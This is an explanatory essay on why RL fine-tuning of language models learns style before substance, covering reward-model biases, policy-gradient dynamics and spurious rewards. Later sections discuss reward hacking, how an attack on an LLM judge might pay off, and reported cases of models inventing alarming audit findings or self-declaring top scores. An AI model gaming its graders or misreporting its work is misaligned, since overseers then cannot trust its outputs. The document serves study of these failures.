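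The correction did not cleanly remove sycophancy. On one dataset it cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16%, but on questions the model had got wrong by itself, it also cut acceptance of right suggestions from 57% to 16.8%. Users are often right, so agreement is a reasonable thing to reward, and the same internal direction seems to encode both justified agreement and sycophancy. Fein and colleagues class sycophancy and sensitivity to model style as high-complexity biases, and length, hedging and position as low-complexity ones. These labels describe whether a simple correction works and don't explain how the network computes the bias.

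Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, going from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length, position and hedging corrections combined. In a test closer to practical use, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to arithmetic questions. The length correction nearly eliminated the link between length and score, but the share of correct picks rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Removing a bias doesn't train the grader to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Fein and colleagues also warn that correcting one feature of style may shift the reward to another, since these features tend to occur together.

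### Why substance is harder to grade

A grader can see headings, length and tone just by reading the text. To grade substance, it may have to do much of the work the task required, such as testing the inequality. Experiments by Ma and colleagues showed that a reference solution helps with grading proofs, but many tasks have none. For example, a research plan has no reference solution because nobody knows how the project will turn out.

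*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can judge such plans. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. At first the researchers barely agreed. When one preferred one proposal to another, a second shared that preference only 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% for judgments they had marked as strongly confident. The final test uses 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Estimated human agreement on these pairs is 77%.

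The transcripts explain some of the disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which is noise. In 23%, the researchers expected different experimental results, and in 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In these last two groups, it isn't clear that a proposal has a single true $q$ for a grader to find.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of pairs, and the lowest-scoring model matched them on about 41%. With only 92 pairs, guessing will usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is only just better than guessing. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

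Part of the failure looks like a shortcut in which the models judged a proposal by how well it answered its research question. The instructions said not to focus on this fit, but when both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied on it 42% of the time. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Fit is easier to check than an experiment's merit because it only requires comparing two texts. Baig and colleagues report that swapping the order of the proposals also moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

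The gap between 60% and 77% warrants caution. The labels record which proposals ten researchers preferred, which may differ from what would have worked. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. On the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

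Still, strength at other tasks doesn't seem to be enough. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the best models on general agentic benchmarks.

Models do much better at research when experiments supply the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts and used computing power an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts. Designing experiments and comparing written proposals are different skills, so the two findings don't conflict. But grading by experiment takes a lot of computing power. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so grading the 512 answers in one *DeepSeek-R1*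 training step this way would take up to about 20,000 chip-hours.

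## Why the easy strategy is learned first

A model can learn style first even when the grader gives careful work the highest score. Suppose the grader of the faulty proof gives some credit for headings and confidence, and more for finding the broken inequality. The model's answers may become tidier and more confident long before the model gets better at testing inequalities.

A model learns the easy strategy first for two reasons. One is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn easily extracted features before complex ones. The other is reach, or how often the model already tries a strategy. Training can only reinforce answers that the model writes, so it can hardly strengthen a strategy the model almost never tries, however well that strategy would score. Reach doesn't depend only on simplicity, since a model may never happen to try a very simple trick but may readily use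 a complex skill it acquired in pretraining.

### Simplicity bias as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of a set of labelled examples. The description consists of a rule, followed by corrections for whatever the rule gets wrong. For a rule $p$ and $N$ examples, its expected length in bits is, apart from a constant,

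$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule costs because its predictions differ from the true probabilities. The cost of the rule is paid once, but the cost of its errors grows with every example. A cheap, rough rule therefore gives the shorter description when there are few examples, and an expensive, accurate one does when there are many. Setting the two totals equal gives the point at which they switch:

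$$N^* = \frac{L(\text{complex}) - L(\text{simple})}{D(\text{simple}) - D(\text{complex})}$$

For example, suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and wastes half a bit per example, while the proper rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes nothing. The shortcut is the better choice up to 1,800 examples, or up to 18,000 if it wastes only a twentieth of a bit per example.

Nobody can compute the shortest description of a neural network, so Marty and colleagues estimated $L(p)$ from how quickly a network learns the rule. This is nearly circular, because if "simple" just means "quickly learned", networks learn simple rules quickly by definition. But they measured how quickly a network learned each feature separately, with the other features shuffled, and used the results to make a prediction that could have failed about what networks would do when all the features were available together.

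They tested it on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into those below and above five. The intended feature was the digit's shape, and its colour was a simpler but less reliable clue. With few training images, networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In a second experiment, the images also carried watermarks, which were very reliable clues but hard to learn because the network had to memorise each pattern. Networks relied on shape until they had enough images to make the watermarks worth learning. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts that they switch all at once.

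These networks learned from labelled examples, without a reward, and each started from scratch with a fixed number of images. "First" therefore means "with the least data" here, which isn't quite "earliest in training". The two are related in reward-based fine-tuning, because every step brings new answers, but the experiment didn't test this. A language model also starts fine-tuning with a great deal of knowledge. Marty and colleagues suggest that a model learns part of what complex rules require during pretraining, so it needs less data to adopt them later.

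In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that the bias also affects reward-based fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. They rewarded the model for positive text if the prompt had a certain target feature, and for negative text otherwise. A second, spurious feature tended to appear along with the target. In one version, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a rating above six, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating.

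When the two features always appeared together in training, the rewards did not show which one mattered. The researchers then tested the model on prompts that had only one of the two. The easier the target feature was to detect relative to the spurious one, the more reward the model got on these prompts. The researchers measured ease of detection by description length, much as in the compression account.

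They also added counterexamples to the training data, which were prompts with only the spurious feature. The harder the target was to detect, the more counterexamples the model needed before it stopped following the spurious feature. In a task based on the words "film" and "movie", 1% of the training prompts was enough, while the task with ratings needed 5% and one based on counting spaces needed 50%.

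The model didn't always learn the right rule when it abandoned the shortcut. In most tasks, counterexamples did not reliably help on prompts that had only the target feature. In the space-counting task, training with a large share of counterexamples also sharply reduced the reward on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues think the model may have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt.

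The study used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and tested only one spurious feature at a time. The features were in the prompt, so the experiment shows which cue a model uses to decide what to write, but doesn't compare a confident tone with careful checking in the answer itself.

A more recent theoretical paper, *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), derives a theorem that training on outcomes favours shortcuts over reasoning. The theorem can't be evidence that shortcuts are easier to learn, because it assumes that they are much easier. It also assumes that, on the training data, the shortcut predicts the reward so well that reasoning adds nothing.

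### Reach in a simple model

We can isolate the effect of reach in a model with no simplicity bias at all. Suppose a policy answers one prompt by choosing among a few strategies, where strategy $i$ has probability $p_i$ and average score $r_i$. The probabilities come from a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers called logits, $z_i$, into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

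The average reward is $\bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$. Raising one logit makes its own strategy more likely and all the others less likely:

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i} = p_j(\delta_{ij} - p_i)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same strategy and 0 otherwise. The effect of logit $i$ on the average reward is then

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = \sum_j r_j\, p_j(\delta_{ij} - p_i) = p_i(r_i - \bar r)$$

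Policy gradient training changes each strategy's logit at a rate proportional to $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$. Here $p_i$ is how often the policy samples the strategy (its reach), and $r_i - \bar r$ is the strategy's advantage before any division by the standard deviation.

Suppose the policy can give a plain answer, a styled answer with headings and a confident verdict, or a worked answer that tests the inequality. The average score starts at 0.486.

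| Strategy | Starting probability | Score | Score minus average | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.79 | 0.4 | −0.086 | −0.0679 |
| Styled | 0.20 | 0.8 | +0.314 | +0.0628 |
| Worked-through | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.514 | +0.0051 |

The worked-through answer has the highest score and the largest advantage, but the styled answer's logit grows about 12 times faster because the policy samples that answer 20 times as often.

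The factor of 12 exaggerates the difference in probabilities, because both strategies become more likely as the plain answer becomes less likely. Relative to its starting value, the probability of a styled answer initially grows a little over twice as fast as that of a worked-through one. Even so, under the equation, by the time plain and styled answers are equally common, at about 49% each, worked-through answers have risen only from 1% to 1.3%.

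In practice, the algorithm estimates these rates from samples. With groups of eight answers, 83% of groups contain at least one styled answer, but only 8% contain a worked-through one. When a worked-through answer appears, the algorithm reinforces it strongly. In a group with six plain answers, one styled answer and one worked-through answer, the advantages are −0.56, +1.24 and +2.14. But the 92% of groups without a worked-through answer can only teach the model to prefer styled answers to plain ones.

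Chance in sampling can also affect which strategy is learned. The research group Geodesic studied the same equation in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. When two strategies tie for the highest score and training follows the exact gradient, the one that starts out more likely steadily extends its lead. When the two start out equally likely and training relies on samples, either can win, depending on which the policy happens to sample early. Small batches and large steps make the outcome more variable.

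This model gives every strategy its own logit, but a language model's strategies all share the same parameters, so reinforcing one changes others. Learning to write numbered steps might make the model more likely to check each step, or it might leave less room for checking.

The model also has only one prompt. A real policy that learns to test inequalities in easy proofs may start doing so in hard ones, where it would almost never have tried before. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, diverse training can make up for a low starting probability, and each tenfold drop in that probability requires about the same proportional increase in diversity. Geodesic warns that its toy models don't prove that the same effects occur in language models.

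### When the common route also has the larger advantage

In the example above, the worked-through answer is held back only because it is rare. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, analyse a case in which the rare reasoning also has the smaller advantage.

Reasoning can be represented as a path through a network of statements, from a question to an answer. From each statement, the pretrained model is likely to take some next steps and very unlikely to take others. An easy chain of reasoning contains only likely steps, while a hard one contains at least one unlikely step. For example, the model can decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11 by comparing the digits from left to right, which is the easy chain, or by doing the arithmetic, which is the hard one. Both work here, but only the arithmetic works for a question such as whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater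 than 2.11 + 1.0.

Their main assumption is that a valid chain's likelihood is exactly proportional to the number of questions it answers correctly. They base this on the common practice of measuring a question's difficulty by how often a model gets it right. Their Proposition 3.2 is that wherever an easy and a hard chain diverge, the easy chain's next step has the larger advantage. The easy chain is therefore ahead on both factors in the softmax equation, and its lead grows with every update.

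They prove from this that training eventually pushes the probability of every hard chain for the task below any given threshold. The model then fails the questions it can answer only with a hard chain. The proof assumes exact gradients, accurate advantages and no penalty for drifting from the original model.

They also simulated a very small network with four layers of two statements each. Before training, 21.7% of the paths for the target task were valid easy chains, 8.1% were valid hard chains, and the rest were invalid. After training with a basic policy-gradient method, 94.3% were easy and 3.4% were hard. The policy produced valid chains far more often, but was less than half as likely to use a hard one. With a drift penalty, 46.5% were easy and 16.3% were hard, so the loss of hard chains is not inevitable.

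The result depends heavily on the proportionality assumption. If a rare chain solved more questions than a common one, as the worked-through answer does in the softmax example, it could have the larger advantage. Bu and colleagues say they don't claim their results apply directly to large language models. Unlike a stylistic shortcut, their easy chains earn reward by reaching correct answers, so the result is about narrow reasoning rather than empty confidence.

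### Primacy bias

Experiments with a real language model also suggest that training improves what the model can already do. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The paper defines primacy bias as a network's tendency to rely too much on what it learned earliest, which for a language model is its pretraining.

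They first tested the idea on images of digits, where they could control the pretraining. They made some digits common in the pretraining data and others rare, then fine-tuned the network with a reward of 1 for naming the right digit. The more uneven the pretraining data was, the more fine-tuning the network needed to master the rare digits.

In an experiment with language models, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems. They excluded problems that the final model never solved, sorted the rest by difficulty and trained a separate copy of the model on each level. Only the copies trained on easier problems improved much, and those trained exclusively on the hardest problems still made little progress on them.

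The small gains on hard problems were still useful. The table shows Pass@128, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts, on three mathematics tests after 512 training steps.

| Training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy problems | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
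| Hard problems | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on easy problems reduced the range of problems the model could solve. Training on hard ones roughly preserved that range, and widened it slightly on two of the tests. When the researchers continued the hard-problem run to 2,048 steps, overall Pass@128 fell because the model lost the ability to solve easier problems, even while it solved more and more of the problems the original model had never solved.

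Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slow progress on hard problems to "lazy" training, in which a network makes new use of its existing internal features but hardly changes them. If so, a linear approximation around the original model should predict the trained model's behaviour. The gap between the approximation and the trained model, measured by KL divergence, was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and about 13 and 18 for two models trained on example answers. But those two may just have moved further from their starting points, and a linear approximation gets worse with distance whatever the training method.

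How rarely the model finds a correct answer could also explain part of the result. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. The model learns nothing from those groups because all their answers get the same score. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the slow progress came from this shortage of successes and how much from rigid internal features.

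### Habits already in the base model

If a model first learns the strategies it can reach most easily, training should strengthen habits that were already common, and it may do so even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several kinds of reward. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised this score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only a particular set of wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding any answer in the right format by 13.8. Assigning rewards by coin toss raised it by 21.4 points.

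Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before this training, it already did so in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on answers without it. With most of the rewards, the share of answers with code rose to around 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%.

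To test whether the habit caused the gain, the researchers told the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. They also trained a version that got the format reward only for answers without Python, and that reward no longer improved accuracy. The wrong-answer reward still helped under the same restriction, so code wasn't the only useful habit that training could bring out.

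Random rewards can strengthen a behaviour, even though their pushes up and down would seem to cancel out. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to the cap that the algorithm places on how much one batch can change a token's probability. Suppose the cap is 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit of 108%, but it can reach the lower limit of 72%. The cap then blocks some of the downward pushes but none of the upward ones, so likely tokens tend to become more likely. When the researchers removed the effect of the cap in three ways, the steady rise in the use of code disappeared, and the results varied with the random seed. This mechanism is separate from the softmax equation, in which a random reward has no average effect, but both favour what the model already does.

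The results depend heavily on the model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers produced little improvement in Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

Researchers also disagree about what the gains mean. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) warns that data contamination can make such results unreliable, because a model may have seen the test problems during pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with these rewards switches the model from reasoning to memorised answers. In the original experiments, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, a competition test. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's training data ended, rewards not based on correct answers produced gains of −0.4 to 4.5 points. This fits contamination, although the two tests may differ in other ways. *Exploration vs Exploitation*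 (2025) instead finds that random rewards combined with the cap mainly change the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the comparison itself, arguing that a claim of better reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat the original model with a good prompt, which needs no training. The effect of the Python prompt supports their argument. But these objections are mostly about whether the model got better at reasoning. They don't undermine the finding that training strengthened an existing habit even though the reward didn't favor it.

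The habit also came first when the model was rewarded for correct answers. The share of answers with code rose sharply, then gradually fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary prose. By step 150, the share was down to 47%, below its starting level, while accuracy had reached 78.2%. This is unusually direct evidence that the easy strategy is learned first, though here it was a fairly good strategy rather than an empty style.

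Qwen's pretraining data is not public, so nobody outside the company can trace where the habit came from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models. The pretraining data included up to three collections of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses prose. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

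This reward did not depend on format, but the models quickly came to use one format almost exclusively. In a typical run, this happened within the first pass through the training problems, when accuracy also rose fastest. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the models kept giving some answers in another format and reached similar final accuracy. Training also did more than select a format, since larger models trained only on school problems improved on the harder MATH-500, in one case from 33.4% to 43.6%.

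### When the better strategy comes first

The easy strategy tends to come first because it usually starts out more common, so a different start can reverse the order. If we swap the starting probabilities in the softmax example, so that worked-through answers have 20% and styled ones 1%, the worked-through logit grows about 34 times faster than the styled one. A smaller change is also enough. If plain answers stay at 79%, the worked-through logit is already the faster of the two when worked-through answers start at 8% and styled ones at 13%. (This is the reason for warm starts, in which developers teach a model the desired strategy before reinforcement learning begins.)

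The same applies to reward hacking. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but also knows a hack that always works. If both strategies are equally likely at the start, the model learns the hack. If the hack is rare enough at the start, the model learns to do the tasks honestly first, even though the hack scores higher, and learns the hack only with further training.

The order also depends on which other strategies the model has. If a policy has only two strategies, the average score lies between theirs, so under the exact softmax equation the better strategy becomes more likely from the first step, however rare it is. A shortcut can grow only if the model also has a third, worse strategy for it to replace, as when styled answers replace plain ones in the example.

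A reversal of this kind occurred in Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose relative of the mathematics model. Before training, it used code in 92.2% of its answers, with an accuracy of 39.9%, compared with 61.5% for its rare answers in prose. Code seemed to be the problem, since telling the model to use Python cut its overall accuracy from 41.6% to 22.2%. According to *Spurious Rewards*, training with correct answers moved the model away from code and toward prose, the strategy it had rarely used. Averaged over the rewards that had this effect, problems on which the model switched from code to prose accounted for 93.9% of the improvement.

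Zhao and colleagues found a similar reversal, along with two cases that the softmax equation doesn't explain. One of their smaller models began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the more accurate TinyGSM format, but it soon settled on TinyGSM. When they doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, the new model started with a similar mix and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and its final accuracy was lower. A larger model, with a billion parameters, settled on prose, which was its rarest format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to answer correctly in prose. If so, the outcome also depends on how quickly each strategy can improve with practice, which the softmax example leaves out by giving each strategy a fixed score.

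## When training moves on from style and when it stops there

Learning the shortcut first does little lasting harm if training later replaces it with a better strategy. This happens when the grader scores careful work higher than the shortcut and the policy sometimes produces careful work. If either condition fails, more training of the same kind won't remove the shortcut.

Headroom is the gap between the shortcut's score and the highest score available. In the three-strategy example, a styled answer to the question about the faulty proof scores 0.8, and a worked-through answer, which tests the inequality, scores 1.0. Suppose styled answers have taken over and only 1% of answers are worked through. The average score is then 0.802, so a worked-through answer still has an advantage of about 0.2. If the grader also gave styled answers 1.0, that advantage would be zero and the reward would not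 favour testing the inequality.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model, applies the rule from the softmax equation, frequency times advantage, to real training runs. The developers measured how common each behaviour was just before reinforcement learning. These frequencies partly predicted the final model's behaviour, but some behaviours became far more or less common during training. Adding each behaviour's advantage under the reward improved the predictions. The developers compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs.

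### How long the delay lasts

In the three-strategy example, styled answers catch up with plain ones after about 8 units of time, where each logit changes by $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$ per unit. The share of worked-through answers then falls to about 0.2%, even though they have the highest score throughout, because training is still mostly replacing plain answers with styled ones. Their share recovers only once plain answers have become even rarer than worked-through ones. Worked-through answers overtake styled answers after roughly 2,600 units, about 300 times as long as styled answers took to catch up with plain ones.

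A training run can easily end before then. A developer who looked at the model halfway through would see careful work becoming rarer and might conclude that the grader penalised it.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on how models lose strategies during training, describes a related effect. In its equations, reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of other answers, including answers to other prompts. A correct strategy that applies to few prompts gets little reinforcement this way and can lose probability to strategies that apply to many. Style has an advantage here because headings and a confident tone look much the same in every answer, while checking a proof and checking a recipe produce very different text.

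Dividing by the standard deviation shortens the delay. In a group of eight with seven styled answers and one worked-through answer, the mean is 0.825 and the standard deviation is about 0.066. The worked-through answer therefore gets an advantage of about +2.6, which is 13 times the raw advantage of 0.2, and each styled answer gets about −0.4. A single best answer among eight gets +2.6 whether it leads by 0.2 or by 0.002.

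This holds only if the grader gives equally good answers exactly the same score. Suppose each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The worked-through answer then gets the highest mark in its group about 71% of the time with a gap of 0.2, 39% with a gap of 0.1, and 24% with a gap of 0.05, compared with 12.5% by chance. Noise also affects groups that contain only styled answers, which would otherwise have no effect on training. The algorithm turns random differences into full-sized advantages, which push the model towards whatever the answers that happened to score higher had in common. These pushes average out over many answers, but a strategy that makes up 0.2% of answers provides few examples to average over.

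Two graders can therefore rank every answer identically and still train a model at very different speeds. If one scores the three strategies 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 and the other scores them 0.4, 0.98 and 1.0, the gain in reward from moving beyond style is ten times larger with the first. A benchmark such as RewardBench 2, which tests only the ranking, would score both graders the same.

### Flat scores with different causes

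When nearly all sampled answers get the same high score, the grader is saturated and no longer separates them. If this happens because style alone earns full marks, sampling more answers won't help, since even a perfect one would score no higher. But scores can also level off at 0.8 because the policy never tests the inequality. A worked-through answer would then score higher, so the developer has to change what the policy tries rather than improve the grader. The advantages are zero in both cases, so a developer can't distinguish them from the updates alone.

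Training can fail to reinforce a strategy that is possible but rare. A behaviour that appears once in a million answers would occur only about five times in the main run of *DeepSeek-R1*, too rarely for training to favour it over common behaviours. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the point to motives. A model can reach the same answer through different kinds of reasoning, and reward can only strengthen the kinds that occur during training. If the model never tests an inequality out of concern for whether the proof is right, training can't reinforce that concern.

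Some evidence suggests that learning can continue after an early change has levelled off. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked three features of a model's internal activity over 20 steps of training on school mathematics, with a program checking the answers. At the start, one feature correlated with high reward, one with low reward and one with neither. Each feature's direction of change matched its initial correlation. The changes soon levelled off, while the share of correct answers kept rising. Because the program rewarded only correct answers, the model could keep earning more reward until it solved every problem. The experiment didn't look at style in particular, and 20 steps is a short run.

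### Why training needs simple examples

Careful work often takes several steps, and an untrained policy may almost never get them all right. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically when training can still find the whole procedure by rewarding only the final answer.

In the task, a model receives a shuffled list of links that form two separate chains of points, along with a starting point on one chain. It has to name the point at the end of that chain. It may write intermediate points first, and its attempt finishes as soon as it writes the end of either chain. The reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with a fixed number of layers can't solve every version of the task in a single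 step. It can solve them all by writing out one point after another.

A model that mostly walks backwards and only occasionally forwards can still earn the reward, because if it almost never switches chains, it eventually reaches the correct end. Even so, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads a simple one-layer transformer to follow the chain directly if enough training examples start near the end. The model then also solves longer examples than it saw in training. Without the examples that start near the end, its behaviour barely changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

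A rough calculation shows why distance matters so much. Suppose an untrained model picks the right next point 60% of the time, and after any mistake is equally likely to finish at either end. If the starting point is one step from the end, a correct first step raises the chance of reward from 50% to 100%. At ten steps, it raises the chance by only half a percentage point, because the model will probably make a mistake later. The reward is then almost no evidence of whether the first step was right. The model can learn the step from short examples and repeat it on long ones.

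Ran-Milo and colleagues also report that their experiments on artificial data and on mathematical reasoning with Qwen-based models agree with the theory. But the theorem covers a task in which one procedure works at every length. Competition mathematics has no such procedure, which may be why, in the study of primacy bias, the language model trained only on easy problems ended up solving a narrower range of them.

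Judged text may also leave less headroom above style. In the chain task, a guess earns 0.5 on average and only following the right chain earns more, so the headroom is guaranteed. An LLM judge, however, may give 0.8 to a confident verdict with no checking behind it. Simple examples would help with the faulty proof if they were short proofs in which the judge could spot a false inequality, because checking would then be easy to sample and would earn more than style. They could backfire if most of the short proofs were valid, because a policy could then earn nearly full marks by declaring every proof valid.

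### When a simple rule leads to the full one

Headroom can also change during training. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied something close to headroom in an experiment with 207 people. Participants sorted pictures of bugs into good and bad, and were told the right answer after each attempt. The bugs differed in wings, antennae and body pattern. One feature, such as the wings, was enough to classify six of the eight kinds of bug, while the other two were exceptions. The researchers also trained a small neural network on the exact sequence of bugs each participant saw.

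All participants saw the same number of each kind of bug, but the order differed between groups. In one group, exceptions made up a quarter of the bugs throughout, so the simple rule was right 75% of the time. In a second, the share of exceptions rose from zero to half, which lowered the rule's accuracy from 100% to 50%. In the third, the share fell from half to zero. The table shows how many people and networks followed each strategy in a final test.

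| Order of training | People, rule with exceptions | People, rule only | Networks, rule with exceptions | Networks, rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| Exceptions mixed in throughout | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Exceptions become rarer | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

The simple rule was often a step towards the full strategy. When exceptions were mixed in throughout, people who followed only the rule in one block of trials had switched to the full strategy by the next block 30.4% of the time, compared with 11.5% for people who were guessing or following another wrong strategy. That comparison doesn't prove that learning the rule helped, because attentive people may have been quicker to find both. The effect of the order is better evidence, since the researchers assigned the order at random.

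The group whose exceptions became rarer shows how a shortcut can return. Only 1.4% of these participants followed the rule alone in the first block, when exceptions were common, but 36.1% did by the fourth. By then the rule gave the right answer almost every time, so remembering the exceptions gained them little. A developer who starts with hard proofs and then moves to a large stock of routine ones could cause a similar decline in checking.

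A shortcut can be hard to leave even when a better strategy would earn more reward. Rubruck and colleagues explain this by what happens inside the networks. A network that has learned to classify bugs by their wings hardly responds to antennae any more, and training makes only small changes to features that produce so little activity. Introducing exceptions gradually helps the network recover the features it had dropped.

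The comparison with fine-tuning is loose. People and networks in this experiment saw the right answer after every attempt, so they could learn the full strategy without ever trying it, which a policy trained on rewards can't do. The simple rule was also part of the full strategy. In the same way, setting out a proof in numbered steps may lead a model towards checking each step, but it is hard to see how a confident tone would.

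### Why models don't fight harder for a judge's approval

Models don't write only flourishes, so LLM judges must give some credit for substance, and a flourish alone must earn less than the maximum score. In cybersecurity tests, models have gone to great lengths to reach their goal, including attacking real systems. A judge of tone or candour should be a target too, since text that takes control of its verdict could raise the score to the maximum. It is therefore puzzling that users mostly notice stock phrases in ordinary conversations.

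Training may stop at style because flourishes and a modest amount of real work already earn nearly full marks, which would leave an elaborate attack almost nothing to gain. This explanation fits the stylistic tics well, but AI companies don't publish the scores their judges give during training, so outsiders can't check it.

Another is that models can't do it. During a conversation, a model usually can't access the computer that runs the judge, so it can influence the judge only through its answer. That rules out many attacks but not all, because LLM judges are demonstrably sensitive to wording. Today's models seem capable enough to eventually find a phrase that misleads one.

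The score lost when an attempt fails may explain more. Suppose an ordinary answer earns 0.8, a successful attack on the judge earns 1.0, and a failed one earns 0.2 because the answer is odd and neglects the question. The attack then raises the expected score only if it works more than 75% of the time. Clumsy early attempts would score below average, so training would make them rarer, even if a practised version would do very well. Now take a security task that the model solves honestly 5% of the time and that gives nothing for failure. An exploit that works 10% of the time doubles the expected score, and when it fails it scores zero, as most honest attempts do. On this account, elaborate exploits appear where honest work usually fails, whatever kind of grader is used.

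The grader's complexity may also matter. A model can easily predict that a hidden test checks one number. It is harder to predict what will score well when the judge follows a long rubric written for the task and the prompt looks like a real user's request, so the easiest way to score well may be to help the user.

Models sometimes game judges, and the known cases tend to be simple. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small Qwen model score its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria and used the scores as its reward. The 60 runs developed very different personalities, and one learned to announce "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they scored each investigation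 separately, the model learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Neither trick required a plan against the judge, but Rosu and Wang's model had to invent findings to suit each investigation, which takes more than repeating a stock phrase.

These explanations are compatible, but the one based on what the model loses when an attack fails has the advantage of being testable. Researchers could keep the judge the same, vary the reward for an ordinary answer, and see whether attacks become more common as that reward falls.

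### Why varied grading may favour general strategies

A developer who wants to get rid of stock phrases might use many different graders, so that no phrase scores well with all of them. The model could then learn a separate habit for each kind of task, or a single strategy that works for every task, such as doing what the user needs or working out what the grader rewards.

*Physics of RL* models the choice between local habits and reasoning about the grader. It describes each type of task by how often the model reasons about reward, how well it scores with and without that reasoning (its skill), and how fast each skill improves with use (learnability). On a single task, reasoning about reward can win if it scores better from the start and the local habit doesn't improve too quickly. It can also win without scoring better at first if its skill improves fast enough to catch up.

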